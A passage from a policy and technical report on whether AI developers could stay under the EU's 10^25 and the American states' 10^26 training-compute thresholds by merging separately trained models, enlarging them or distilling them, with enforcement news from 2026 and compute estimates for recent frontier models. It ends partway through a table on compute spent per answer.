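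If a provider passes 10^25 and fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model, but the duties apply from the moment the model met the legal condition, and the Commission can fine the provider for not notifying. A developer that relies on a doubtful way of counting compute may therefore have been in breach for months. If its model is below the threshold, the developer has no such duties until the Commission designates the model.

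### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and fine providers (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before these powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected providers to have already checked whether their models met the criteria for systemic risk. It asked providers of such models extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce those risks. This account comes from the providers' side, since Mätzler's firm represents AI providers in the EU.

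Enforcement has since concentrated on safety incidents. In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about how many incidents had happened, which of them affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The questions were about how well-known models behaved, not whether a developer had counted its compute correctly.

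The threshold was still 10^25 in December 2026. The EU amended the AI Act that year, but the changes 高 describes left the compute count unchanged; they delayed the rules for high-risk systems and added prohibitions on certain sexual content. The counting rules date from July 2025. The European Commission has said it will review them when experience, technology or court rulings make that necessary, and may amend or withdraw them.

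Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission treats an updated model as the same model, so that deadline still applies when a provider trains an old model further. This broad definition of a model stops providers from restarting the count, but it also gives them a reason to keep updating an old model until the deadline instead of starting a new one.

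In November, several civil society groups wrote to EU leaders calling for full enforcement. According to Uuk's summary of the letter, they objected that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute. The objection applies to most of the counting rules, because outsiders usually can't see how many synthetic samples a company discarded, which of its experiments failed or whose weights it started from.

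## Joining separately trained models

Cracking a training run is useful only if the developer can join the resulting models into one that is about as capable as a model from a single large run. Developers can try this in several ways.

| Method | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Training in stages | Pauses one model's training, saves the weights and resumes later |
| Weight merging | Combines the weights of several models into one model of the same size |
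| Building a mixture of experts | Keeps parts of each model side by side in a larger model, which learns when to use each part |
| Enlargement | Adds new parameters to a trained model and trains it further |
| Routing | Leaves the models separate and sends each query to the most suitable one |

Training in stages produces nearly the same model as training without a break. Developers already save a long run's weights at intervals in case the hardware fails, and a run that resumes with the same data and settings ends up about where it would have without the pause. But training in stages doesn't lower the compute count, because the EU and the American state laws count later training of the same model towards its total. A developer might lower the count only by training models separately.

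### What ten times the compute buys

Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 paper on Chinchilla, the source of the scaling law behind the 15 percent rule for fine-tuning, gives a formula for the loss of a single model:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that no amount of training removes, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third as it trains on more text. Since compute is about 6 × N × D, each compute budget has one combination of N and D that gives the lowest loss.

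| Training compute (FLOP) | Best number of parameters | Best number of tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 117 billion | 14 trillion | 1.69 + 0.070 + 0.085 = 1.845 |
| 10^26 | 330 billion | 50 trillion | 1.69 + 0.049 + 0.060 = 1.799 |

The loss falls from about 1.85 to 1.80. That looks small, but it removes about 30 percent of the loss above the floor.

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from a chart in the original paper and found that the published constants didn't fit them. Their fit has a higher floor, about 1.82, and gives losses of about 1.91 and 1.88 for the same two budgets, which narrows the gap from 0.05 to 0.03. Their constants also favour larger models trained on less text, with fewer than 20 tokens per parameter at this scale, compared with more than 100 under the original constants. Both fits extrapolate from much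 smaller runs, so they only illustrate the effect of splitting on loss.

Training one model with 10^26 operations takes the same total compute as training ten with 10^25 each, but the formula describes only a single model, in which every token helps to adjust the same parameters. Ten separate models must each learn grammar and common facts.

Suppose a developer averages the ten models into one with 117 billion parameters. If the ten had trained on entirely different text and the average kept everything they learned, the formula would give a loss of about 1.805, almost as low as the large run's. If they had all learned the same things, the loss would stay at 1.845. The loss could also be far higher than 1.845 if the models' weights are incompatible.

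### Averaging the weights

Merging normally starts with copies of one model, which the developer trains on different data. Suppose a weight is 0.40 in the original, and training moves it to 0.50 in a maths copy and 0.36 in a coding copy. The average is 0.43, which undoes most of the change in the maths copy and reverses the change in the coding copy. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of merging methods, calls this destructive interference. A method called TIES reduces it by discarding small changes and, where training moved a weight in opposite directions in different copies, keeping only the changes in the dominant direction. Here it would keep 0.50.

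The longer the copies train apart, the more their weights diverge. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, measured the effect on small models with 0.8 to 4 billion parameters. They fine-tuned separate copies for maths, code, following instructions, multilingual text and safety, and merged them at points ranging from a quarter of the ideal training time to five times the ideal. Simple averaging worked best with copies that had trained for less than the ideal time, and lost 14 to 23 percentage points of accuracy at five times the ideal. TIES did better with copies that had trained too long, gaining 2.5 to 8.7 points.

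The TIES result suggests that divergence is manageable, but a cracked training run would be a much harder test. Kozodoi and colleagues trained only adapters, small sets of added weights that limit how far a model can move from its starting point. Each copy also trained repeatedly on the same 10,000 examples, whereas a large run keeps adding new text.

The choice of method also affects safety training. At the largest of the three model sizes, models merged by simple averaging refused at most 25.5 percent of harmful requests, while those merged with TIES refused up to 68.5 percent.

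In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) let the copies move further from their starting model. That model had 7 billion parameters and scored 31.3 on average across seven groups of tests. They trained copies of it for different skills. When the copies had only post-training, averaging their weights gave a score of 36.9. When the maths and coding copies first went through mid-training, a longer stage on large amounts of specialised text, the score fell to 6.5. Splitting a large run would require much more separate training than this mid-training.

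Averaging works well after brief fine-tuning. *Modular Expert Merging for Biomedical Retrieval* (2026) reports that four merged search models outperformed one model fine-tuned on all their data, with about the same compute. Commercial developers also use merging. Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes a model that relies on it to combine different skills, and *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) lists that model among a growing number of systems whose developers post-train specialists separately and then combine them. For some of the others, such as DeepSeek-V3.2, developers combine the specialists by training one model on their outputs, which is closer to packing.

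### Building a mixture of experts

A mixture of experts avoids most of the averaging. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which relates tokens to one another, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The developer keeps every model's feed-forward parts as separate experts, averages or shares the rest, and adds a router, a small component that picks the experts for each token.

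In *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024), Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues at Meta trained three copies of Llama 2 7B separately, one on 201 billion tokens of maths, one on 210 billion of code and one on 42 billion of Wikipedia. They combined these with the original model and trained the result for another 80 billion tokens. The combined model scored 47.9 on average, against 44.5 for a single Llama 2 7B trained further on the same data.

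That comparison favors the joined model, which uses about 11 billion parameters for each token instead of 7 billion. A fairer comparison is with a mixture of experts that the researchers built from identical copies and trained together throughout, using slightly more computing time. It scored 47.3, so training the specialists separately did not measurably lower the joined model's score.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues still needed substantial joint training at the end. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) largely removed this step in *FlexOlmo* so that organisations could contribute to a model without sharing their data. Each contributor trains an expert alongside a frozen copy of the same public model, so the experts learn to work with that model and, indirectly, with one another. A version with four experts scored 38.8 without this preparation and 46.7 with it. A short period of router training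 on public data raised the score to 47.8.

Morrison and colleagues adapted this approach to post-training, and it worked even with the mid-training that had made plain averaging fail. Their joined model had five experts, one each for maths, code, tool use and safety, plus the original model. It scored 49.1, compared with 50.5 for a single model retrained on everything, including mid-training.

| Joined model | Score | Model trained together | Score |
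|---|---|---|---|
| Sukhbaatar and colleagues, four experts | 47.9 | Mixture of experts, slightly more computing time | 47.3 |
| Shi and colleagues, four experts | 47.8 | Mixture of experts, equal compute and half the data | 46.3 |
| Shi and colleagues, four experts | 47.8 | Mixture of experts, double the compute and all the data | 51.5 |
| Shi and colleagues, three experts | 52.8 | OLMo 2 7B, equal compute | 49.8 |
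| Morrison and colleagues, five experts | 49.1 | One 7B model, fully retrained | 50.5 |

Each row uses its own set of tests, so only scores in the same row are comparable. The compute comparisons count only training done after the starting model was built. The joined models also have advantages that this count leaves out. Shi and colleagues' three-expert model, for example, uses 2.5 times as much computation as OLMo 2 7B to answer a question. Averages can also hide large losses. Morrison and colleagues' joined model scored 49.9 on code, nearly ten points below the retrained model, and 38.7 on chat, down from 48.9 before the new experts were added.

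### How little of the training was separate

These results are encouraging for modular training, but they provide little evidence about cracking, because most of the training had already happened in a single ordinary run. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens before Sukhbaatar and colleagues copied it and trained three specialists on a combined 453 billion. Shi and colleagues trained their public model on 1 trillion tokens, and their largest version, with eight experts, added about 400 billion.

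A developer that copied these proportions would gain little room under a threshold. Including the shared initial training, the coding specialist in *Branch-Train-MiX* took 2.21 trillion tokens of training and the finished model took 2.53 trillion, about 15 percent more. For Shi and colleagues' eight-expert model, the total exceeds the largest component by about a third. Joining ten models of 10^25 operations to match one of 10^26, which none of these experiments tried, would require a total ten times the largest component, with almost no shared training.

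They were also small by the standards of the laws. Shi and colleagues' eight-expert model has 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active for each token. Their three-expert version involved more training, because it started from a model pre-trained on 4 trillion tokens, but its total was only about 1.7 × 10^23 operations, roughly a sixtieth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

The best methods also require planning. The parts need a common starting model and compatible designs, and in *FlexOlmo* they must also be trained to be joined. A company could hardly present such models as unrelated projects that it later happened to combine. Under New York's law, the same planning could help show that several companies had acted in concert.

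### Enlarging an existing model

A developer can also train a small model, add parameters to it and continue training. The new parameters may be derived from existing ones or start untrained. The larger model learns faster than one trained from scratch because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20 to 76 percent of training compute, depending on the method.

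With a saving of 20 percent, 10^25 operations could train a model that would take 1.25 × 10^25 from scratch. With a saving of 76 percent, they could train one that would take 4.2 × 10^25. The 76 percent figure deserves little weight for large language models. It comes from DeiT-B, an image model, and the same method saved 39 percent on the language model BERT-Base. Most of the evidence that Pistillo and Villalobos cite involves similarly small models, with at most a few hundred million parameters.

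They distinguish two ways that enlarging a model might avoid a threshold. A developer might keep each stage below the threshold although the total is above it, which the EU's cumulative count and the state laws now prevent. Or enlargement might save enough compute to keep the total below the threshold. They recommend that regulators take the saving into account in this second case, so that an enlarged model faces the same rules as an equally capable one trained from scratch.

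In the second case, the developer really has used less compute and isn't hiding any. Better data and better designs also save compute, and thresholds aren't adjusted for them, so correcting for enlargement alone would be hard to justify. A regulator would also have to pick a figure for the correction from a very wide range.

### Routing queries among separate models

Routing is the simplest way to combine models, because their weights never have to fit together. In Shi and colleagues' tests, a language model read each question and chose one of the separately trained models to answer it. This scored 40.0 or 40.8, depending on which model did the choosing. Plain averaging scored almost as well, at 39.6, and the maths specialist scored 42.5 when it answered every question itself. Combining several models' predictions for each token scored 43.4, but takes more compute per answer.

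Erben and colleagues would not add up the compute of separate models when a developer only routes queries between them, because routing changes no parameters. They argue that such a system rarely has abilities that none of its models has alone, so it is unlikely to have high-impact capabilities unless one of its models does.

A single specialist may be enough to cause concern, though. Shi and colleagues' maths specialist scored 50.4 on maths, close to the 53.4 scored by the mixture of experts trained on all the data with double the compute. If a regulator is worried about one field, such as biology, a specialist below the threshold could matter even if the developer never joins it to another model. Biden's order partly addressed this by setting a much lower threshold for biological models.

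### Sum or maximum

Erben and colleagues consider a developer who combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations, into a mixture of experts. Adding the models' compute gives 10^26 operations, while counting only the largest model gives 10^25. The researchers recommend counting only the largest by default, because this is more practical and because they think the combined model mainly draws on abilities its parts already have, much as a routing system does. They also worry that counting rules could discourage useful techniques, since merging two models doubles the summed compute without doubling what the result can do.

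Erben and colleagues warned that their rule could let a developer hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. If the largest used 9 × 10^24 operations and nine others used 8 × 10^24 each, the total would be 8.1 × 10^25, but only the largest model's 9 × 10^24 would count, which is below the EU's threshold. They saw no evidence that developers would do this widely or that it would use compute efficiently. If such evidence appeared, they wrote, regulators might have to add up the compute used for all the models.

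Their comparison with routing is weak, because a mixture of experts can do better than any of its components. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Shi and colleagues' eight-expert model scored 60.4, while its best component scored 56.5.

The study also recommends a different rule for weight merging, which would count any shared starting model once and add the compute used to train each specialist. Ten models with no shared start would count as 10^26 if the developer averaged their weights, but as 10^25 if it combined them into a mixture of experts. This seems backwards, because averaging ruined Morrison and colleagues' models after mid-training, while a mixture of experts preserved most of their skills.

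The most natural reading of the European Commission's guidelines on merged weights is that the computation used to train every component model should be added together, since the guidelines make no exception for smaller components. They don't specify how to treat a shared starting model, but counting it more than once would make the total higher than the computation actually performed.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^24 operations and makes four copies. The developer trains each copy separately with another 2 × 10^24, then joins the copies and trains the combined model with another 5 × 10^23 operations.

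| What the rule counts | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| The largest component, plus the joint training | 6.5 × 10^24 | No |
| The shared start once, plus all later training | 1.25 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Every component in full, plus the joint training | 2.45 × 10^25 | Yes |

The sum in the middle row is the sensible one to use, because it matches the computation the developer used. It probably overstates how capable the joined model is, but in the EU an overstatement is easier to correct than an undercount. The provider can contest its model's classification, whereas the Commission would have to discover an undercounted model itself.

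Even adding up the training compute of a model's parts may not be enough when the parts come from different companies. Someone who averages ten published models does almost no training, so they would fall far short of the one-third test that normally makes a downstream modifier a provider. The training behind the combined weights could total 10^26 operations without anyone having to report it.

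## Training smaller models on a larger model's outputs

Distillation is the closest counterpart of packing. A developer trains a small model (the student) on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). Most of the compute goes into the teacher. Each student can stay below a threshold and still gain part of the teacher's ability.

### From the teacher's outputs to the student's loss

At each point in a text, a language model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Ordinary pre-training compares these probabilities with the one token that actually follows. Distillation compares them with the teacher's probabilities:

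1. The teacher processes a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token.
2. The student processes the same passage and assigns its own probabilities.
3. The training software calculates a loss from the difference between the two sets.
4. It adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the loss and leaves the teacher's unchanged.

Suppose the passage is "The capital of Australia is", and only three words are possible.

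| | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probability | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Student's probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

A common choice of loss multiplies each of the teacher's probabilities by the logarithm of its ratio to the student's, then adds the results:

0.90 × ln(0.90 ÷ 0.60) + 0.08 × ln(0.08 ÷ 0.30) + 0.02 × ln(0.02 ÷ 0.10) ≈ 0.23

The loss would be zero if the student matched the teacher exactly. Ordinary pre-training would use only the probability of the correct word, giving a loss of −ln 0.60 ≈ 0.51, and would not distinguish Sydney from Melbourne. The teacher's probabilities show that Sydney is the more plausible mistake, so the student can learn more from each token. Developers often train on a weighted sum of the two losses.

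A developer can also have the teacher write text, then train the student on it as if people had written it. The student learns from the words the teacher produced but not from the probabilities the teacher assigned to other words. This is training on synthetic data, although companies often call it distillation too. It requires much less access to the teacher, because any customer can collect a model's text, while getting the full probabilities usually requires the model's weights.

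Synthetic data can make small models much better at particular tasks. Erben and colleagues cite work on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics on which models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80 percent. Training on high-quality synthetic data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 45 to 68 percent, using about 2 percent as much compute as the model's original training. A model with 125 million parameters reached 63 percent. But small models still seem to lack larger models' ability to reason across many subjects.

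### How much ability the student keeps

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a developer who reuses a trained model can match it with as little as about a tenth of the compute. Most of their evidence on distillation concerns the smaller model's size or compute, not whether it performs as well as the larger one. For example, Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters that learned from OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4, used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute, and TinyBERT is 7.5 times smaller than BERT, the model it learned from.

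In the reported comparisons of language models at equal performance, the best distilled models needed 60 percent less compute than models trained without a teacher, a 2.5-fold saving. The tenfold savings reported at equal performance come from related reinforcement learning methods, in which one trained agent helps to train another.

A tenfold saving in compute seems realistic for a single stage of training. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares two ways of finishing the same 8-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 hours of chip time and brought the model to 67.6 percent on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition. Distillation from a larger model took 1,800 hours and brought it to 74.4 percent. The comparison leaves out pre-training, which both versions shared and which used far more compute.

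DeepSeek's results from January 2025 have the same limitation. The company used its reasoning model R1 to prepare about 800,000 examples, then trained several open models on them. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME 2024. The models trained on its examples scored 72.6 percent with 32 billion parameters, 55.5 percent with 7 billion and 28.9 percent with 1.5 billion. A model with 32 billion parameters that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning instead of R1's examples scored 47.0 percent.

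Before DeepSeek trained the largest of these three students on R1's outputs, Alibaba had pre-trained it on 18 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.5 × 10^24 operations. By the same formula, pre-training the model underlying R1 took about 3.3 × 10^24. DeepSeek transferred a skill between two models pre-trained with similar amounts of compute, so this is weak evidence that a student can do without most of the teacher's compute.

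Meta's Llama 4 family, announced in April 2025, is closer to packing. Meta used Behemoth, a very large model still in training, as the teacher for smaller models it released. The compute figures below come from the standard formula and assume that Behemoth trained on 30 trillion tokens. GPQA Diamond is a test of graduate-level science.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | GPQA Diamond |
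|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behemoth | 288 billion | 30 trillion | 5.2 × 10^25 | 73.7 |
| Maverick | 17 billion | 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 69.8 |
| Scout | 17 billion | 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10^24 | 57.2 |

Maverick came within four points of Behemoth with less than a twentieth of the compute. Scout used more compute than Maverick and scored much lower, probably in part because it has only about a quarter as many total parameters. Meta did not publish versions trained without Behemoth, so these scores can't show how much Behemoth helped.

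The compute savings also look smaller once the compute used to train the teacher is included. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge and colleagues at Apple found that distillation can beat ordinary training when the teacher already exists or will serve many students. If a developer has to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training generally uses the total compute better. Packing compute into a teacher solely to keep one student under a threshold would therefore usually waste compute.

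### Counting a student with and without its teacher

Erben and colleagues divide the compute used for synthetic data into three parts: training the teacher model, generating the data, and training the student model on it. Text written by people requires compute only for training the model that learns from it.

Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 280 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens, using about 5 × 10^25 operations. It then trains a student with 17 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens, using about 4 × 10^24. If the teacher supplies probabilities for all 40 trillion tokens, at two operations per parameter for each token, that takes another

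2 × (2.8 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

| What the rule counts for the student | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training | 4 × 10^24 | No |
| Its own training, plus teacher outputs for 5 trillion tokens | 6.8 × 10^24 | No |
| Its own training, plus teacher outputs for all 40 trillion tokens | 2.6 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Its own training, plus all the teacher's training | 5.4 × 10^25 | Yes |
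| Its own training, plus a tenth of the teacher's training | 9 × 10^24 | No |

None of these totals reaches the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws. Those laws have no explicit rule for a teacher model's compute now that New York has dropped its distillation clause.

The European Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher, but its rule on private synthetic data appears to cover the compute used to produce the teacher's outputs. Erben and colleagues would also count the latter when the teacher supplies probabilities. A student that learns from the teacher's probabilities throughout its training could therefore exceed the EU's threshold even though the teacher's training is not counted.

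Meta's method is harder to classify because most of the probabilities came from calculations Behemoth was already performing for its own training. Those calculations trained the teacher, a use the EU excludes, and also produced material for the student, a use the EU appears to include. The guidelines don't specify which rule prevails.

### Why the EU leaves out the teacher's training

The Commission gives no reason for this exclusion. Erben and colleagues explain why counting the teacher's compute would be difficult. Even with complete records, a regulator couldn't tell how much of the teacher's training compute had improved the data it produced. Even if tests showed that the data had raised the student's score by five points, the regulator would have no reliable way to convert those points into operations.

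Dividing the teacher's compute equally among its students would be arbitrary, because the result would depend on the number of students. In the example, each student stays below the threshold if ten share the teacher's compute, but if four share it, each exceeds the threshold with a total of 1.65 × 10^25 FLOP.

Synthetic data is hard to audit, which makes it even harder to assign a share when the data comes from outside the company. Erben and colleagues also want the rules to treat a company that generates synthetic data the same as one that buys it.

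These reasons are less persuasive when one company trains both models. That company knows which teacher it used and how much compute the teacher took to train. A regulator also doesn't have to assign shares of the teacher's compute. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest applying the duties to any student whose teacher exceeds the threshold, regardless of the student's own compute. This rule would be simple, but it would cover even a tiny model for phones if its teacher exceeded the threshold.

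They also suggest lowering the threshold by the same factor that distillation reduces training compute. A tenfold saving would lower it to 10^24 in the EU and 10^25 in the United States. The 2.5-fold saving from their comparison at equal performance would lower the EU's threshold to 4 × 10^24, exactly the amount used to train the student in the example. The choice of study would largely determine which models the law covered.

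The exclusion also fits poorly with the EU's rule on reused weights. The developer would have to count the teacher's 5 × 10^25 operations if it made its student by removing parts of the teacher and training the rest further, but not if it trained a new network on the teacher's outputs, even if the two students performed equally well. The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) warns more broadly that training compute may quickly become a poor proxy for risk as distillation, fine-tuning and small specialised models advance.

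### Whether a student is a new model

The teacher's compute might still count toward the student's total under the guidelines' broad definition of a model. The European Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to separate one model from another. If a provider's student is only a later stage of its teacher, the student's total is at least 5.4 × 10^25.

The law firm DLA Piper takes a similar view of the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. According to its summary, anyone assessing a distilled version of a model above that threshold must take into account the compute used to create the original.

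The list of exclusions suggests the opposite. It excludes the compute used to train a parent model for distillation "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", so the teacher's compute would not count even if teacher and student were treated as one model. But a literal reading would also let a provider use an early version of a model to teach a later one and then exclude the model's own pre-training, which the guidelines require providers to count.

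A student with new weights and its own large pre-training run is most plausibly a separate model, because the Commission considers a model to begin with that run. A student built from the teacher's weights is a continuation of the teacher. The EU Court could still take a broader view, since under the Act's preamble a model's training compute includes activities intended to enhance its capabilities before deployment. Training a teacher solely to improve one student is such an activity.

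The Commission could also designate a student as posing systemic risk without counting the teacher's compute. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein-design model trained with 10^24 operations, because of its state-of-the-art capabilities. Designation might be harder to justify for a general-purpose student, which is often weaker than its teacher.

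### A teacher used only inside the company

Leaving the teacher out of the student's compute count matters less if the Commission can regulate the teacher directly. But a developer might never release the teacher and use it only to train students. Pistillo and Villalobos call such a teacher an "incognito" model.

It is unsettled whether the AI Act covers a larger model that a company uses only internally to train smaller ones. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out arguments on both sides. The Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to providers that place them on the EU market, and its definition of such models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The preamble also exempts a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that don't affect people's rights and aren't essential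 to providing a product or service to others.

A teacher might fail that last condition. The European Commission considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to third parties. Training a commercial student arguably qualifies, since the company couldn't have made the same product without the teacher. The company could reply that customers need only the student, which runs without the teacher once trained.

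Pistillo finds another argument more persuasive. Companies usually build an internal model into a larger system, with software that lets the model carry out tasks. The preamble treats a provider's model as on the market once the provider puts such a system into service. It is still unclear how the Act's references to use in the EU apply to a system that runs elsewhere.

The Act also exempts AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. To interpret this exemption, Pistillo turns to EU chemicals law, which distinguishes small, controlled laboratory work from research aimed at developing products, such as trials in a pilot plant. Using a teacher model to generate trillions of tokens for a commercial student model looks more like product development.

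California's law is clearer on this point because it requires large frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use of their frontier models. A developer can therefore have duties for a teacher model trained with more than 10^26 operations, even if it never releases that model. The teacher in the example was trained with only half that many.

### Learning from another company's model

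A developer can also train a student on the outputs of someone else's model. A team of six trained Orca this way, using OpenAI's models. This lets a small team benefit from a very large training run without paying for it.

In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

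Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed American official said the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The Qwen and DeepSeek figures above don't settle the disagreement, because they compare Chinese companies' models with one another and don't measure how much any developer gained from training on an American model's outputs.

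The EU's exclusion is easiest to defend in such cases. The student's developer didn't train the teacher and usually can't find out how much compute that took. The compute used to generate the outputs is also hard to count, because customers don't know how many parameters a closed model has. It may also be small. If the teacher had 280 billion parameters and the developer collected 100 billion tokens from it, generating them would take about 5.6 × 10^22 operations, or 1.4 percent of the training compute of a student trained with 4 × 10^24 operations.

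But the exclusion also means that a student can gain abilities from a very large training run without coming closer to the threshold. Even thorough tests of the teacher don't establish that the student is safe. Pistillo and Villalobos's proposal to cover every student of a teacher above the threshold would apply here too, but a regulator would first have to prove which model the student had learned from.

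## Leading models trained below the threshold in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic trained some of the most capable models of 2026 with less compute than the American threshold of 10^26 operations. There is no public evidence that it divided its training to stay below the threshold, and better training methods are enough to explain the lower compute. But most compute figures are secret, so outsiders would struggle to notice if a developer did arrange its training around a threshold.

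### Anthropic's disclosure

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, wrote that many of the models used far less than 10^26, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. McCandlish also clarified that the figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong.

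The word "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a forum member who estimates AI companies' compute, replied to backslashN that the statement could be true even if Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26. Nesov had earlier guessed 3 × 10^26 for the initial training of the Opus 4 models, but now thinks several of them were below 10^26.

If a Claude model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, California's S.B. 53 would not require a transparency report for it, however capable it was. The EU's rules for systemic risk would still cover it.

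These conclusions also depend on how Anthropic counted. 机器之心 describes the figures as compute for a single training run, but the state laws also count all later training of the same model, and the EU further includes compute used to generate private synthetic data. Nesov suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic keep pre-training existing models and release versions along the way. If so, the legal total for each version would include the compute from every earlier stage.

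Kaplan also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any run above 10^26, even if nothing limited the pace of its research. Compute would still be "perhaps the most important resource", because experiments and synthetic data use so much of it. A company's total compute use could therefore keep growing while the compute counted toward each finished model stayed below the threshold.

### How fast training gets cheaper

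Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress, meaning better designs, data and training methods that get more out of the same compute. The forum essay *My picture of the present in AI* gives a similar guess, that algorithmic progress accounts for perhaps 60 to 80 percent of all AI progress.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The paper uses overlapping results to work out how hard each test was, which puts models on a single scale of ability even if they never took the same tests. It then compares how much compute models from different dates needed to reach the same level.

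At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year, and fewer than 10^25 after a little over 15 months. Waiting would reduce the compute a developer needs by about as much as distillation does in the most optimistic estimates, without splitting the training run.

The sixfold figure relies on outside estimates of compute. If these are too high for recent models, as Kaplan says they are for Claude, efficiency has improved faster than the figure suggests. The method also can't distinguish efficiency from packing. When a small model learns from a large one's outputs, it appears in the data only as a capable model that needed little compute.

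### More ability from post-training

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which had come out six months earlier. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the compute behind AI models, concluded this in September 2025. It attributed the decline to OpenAI finding better returns from post-training a smaller model than from another very large pre-training run. Epoch AI expected the decline to be temporary because OpenAI would later apply the same methods to larger models.

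OpenAI probably wasn't trying to avoid an American threshold when it trained GPT-5. President Trump had revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and Governor Newsom didn't sign S.B. 53 until September, after GPT-5's release.

Figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 show how much post-training can add. The table gives each model's loss after pre-training, where lower is better. AECI is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

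| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equal after pre-training but finished 22 points apart. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* explains that the losses of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models are not comparable because each company measured them on different text. Anthropic also tested Claude in its best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public one.

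The timing of broader AI progress fits this account. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

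The EU and the state laws both include reinforcement learning in their compute totals, so work moved from pre-training to post-training still counts. The move keeps a developer further below the threshold only if post-training adds more capability per operation than pre-training does.

### Compute spent on answers

Extra computation on each answer can also substitute for training. A model might reason at length, or produce many answers and pick the best. Hooker objected that thresholds ignore this computation, and Pistillo and Villalobos estimate how much training compute it can replace.

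| Tasks | Extra computation per answer | Training compute it can replace |
|---|---|---|
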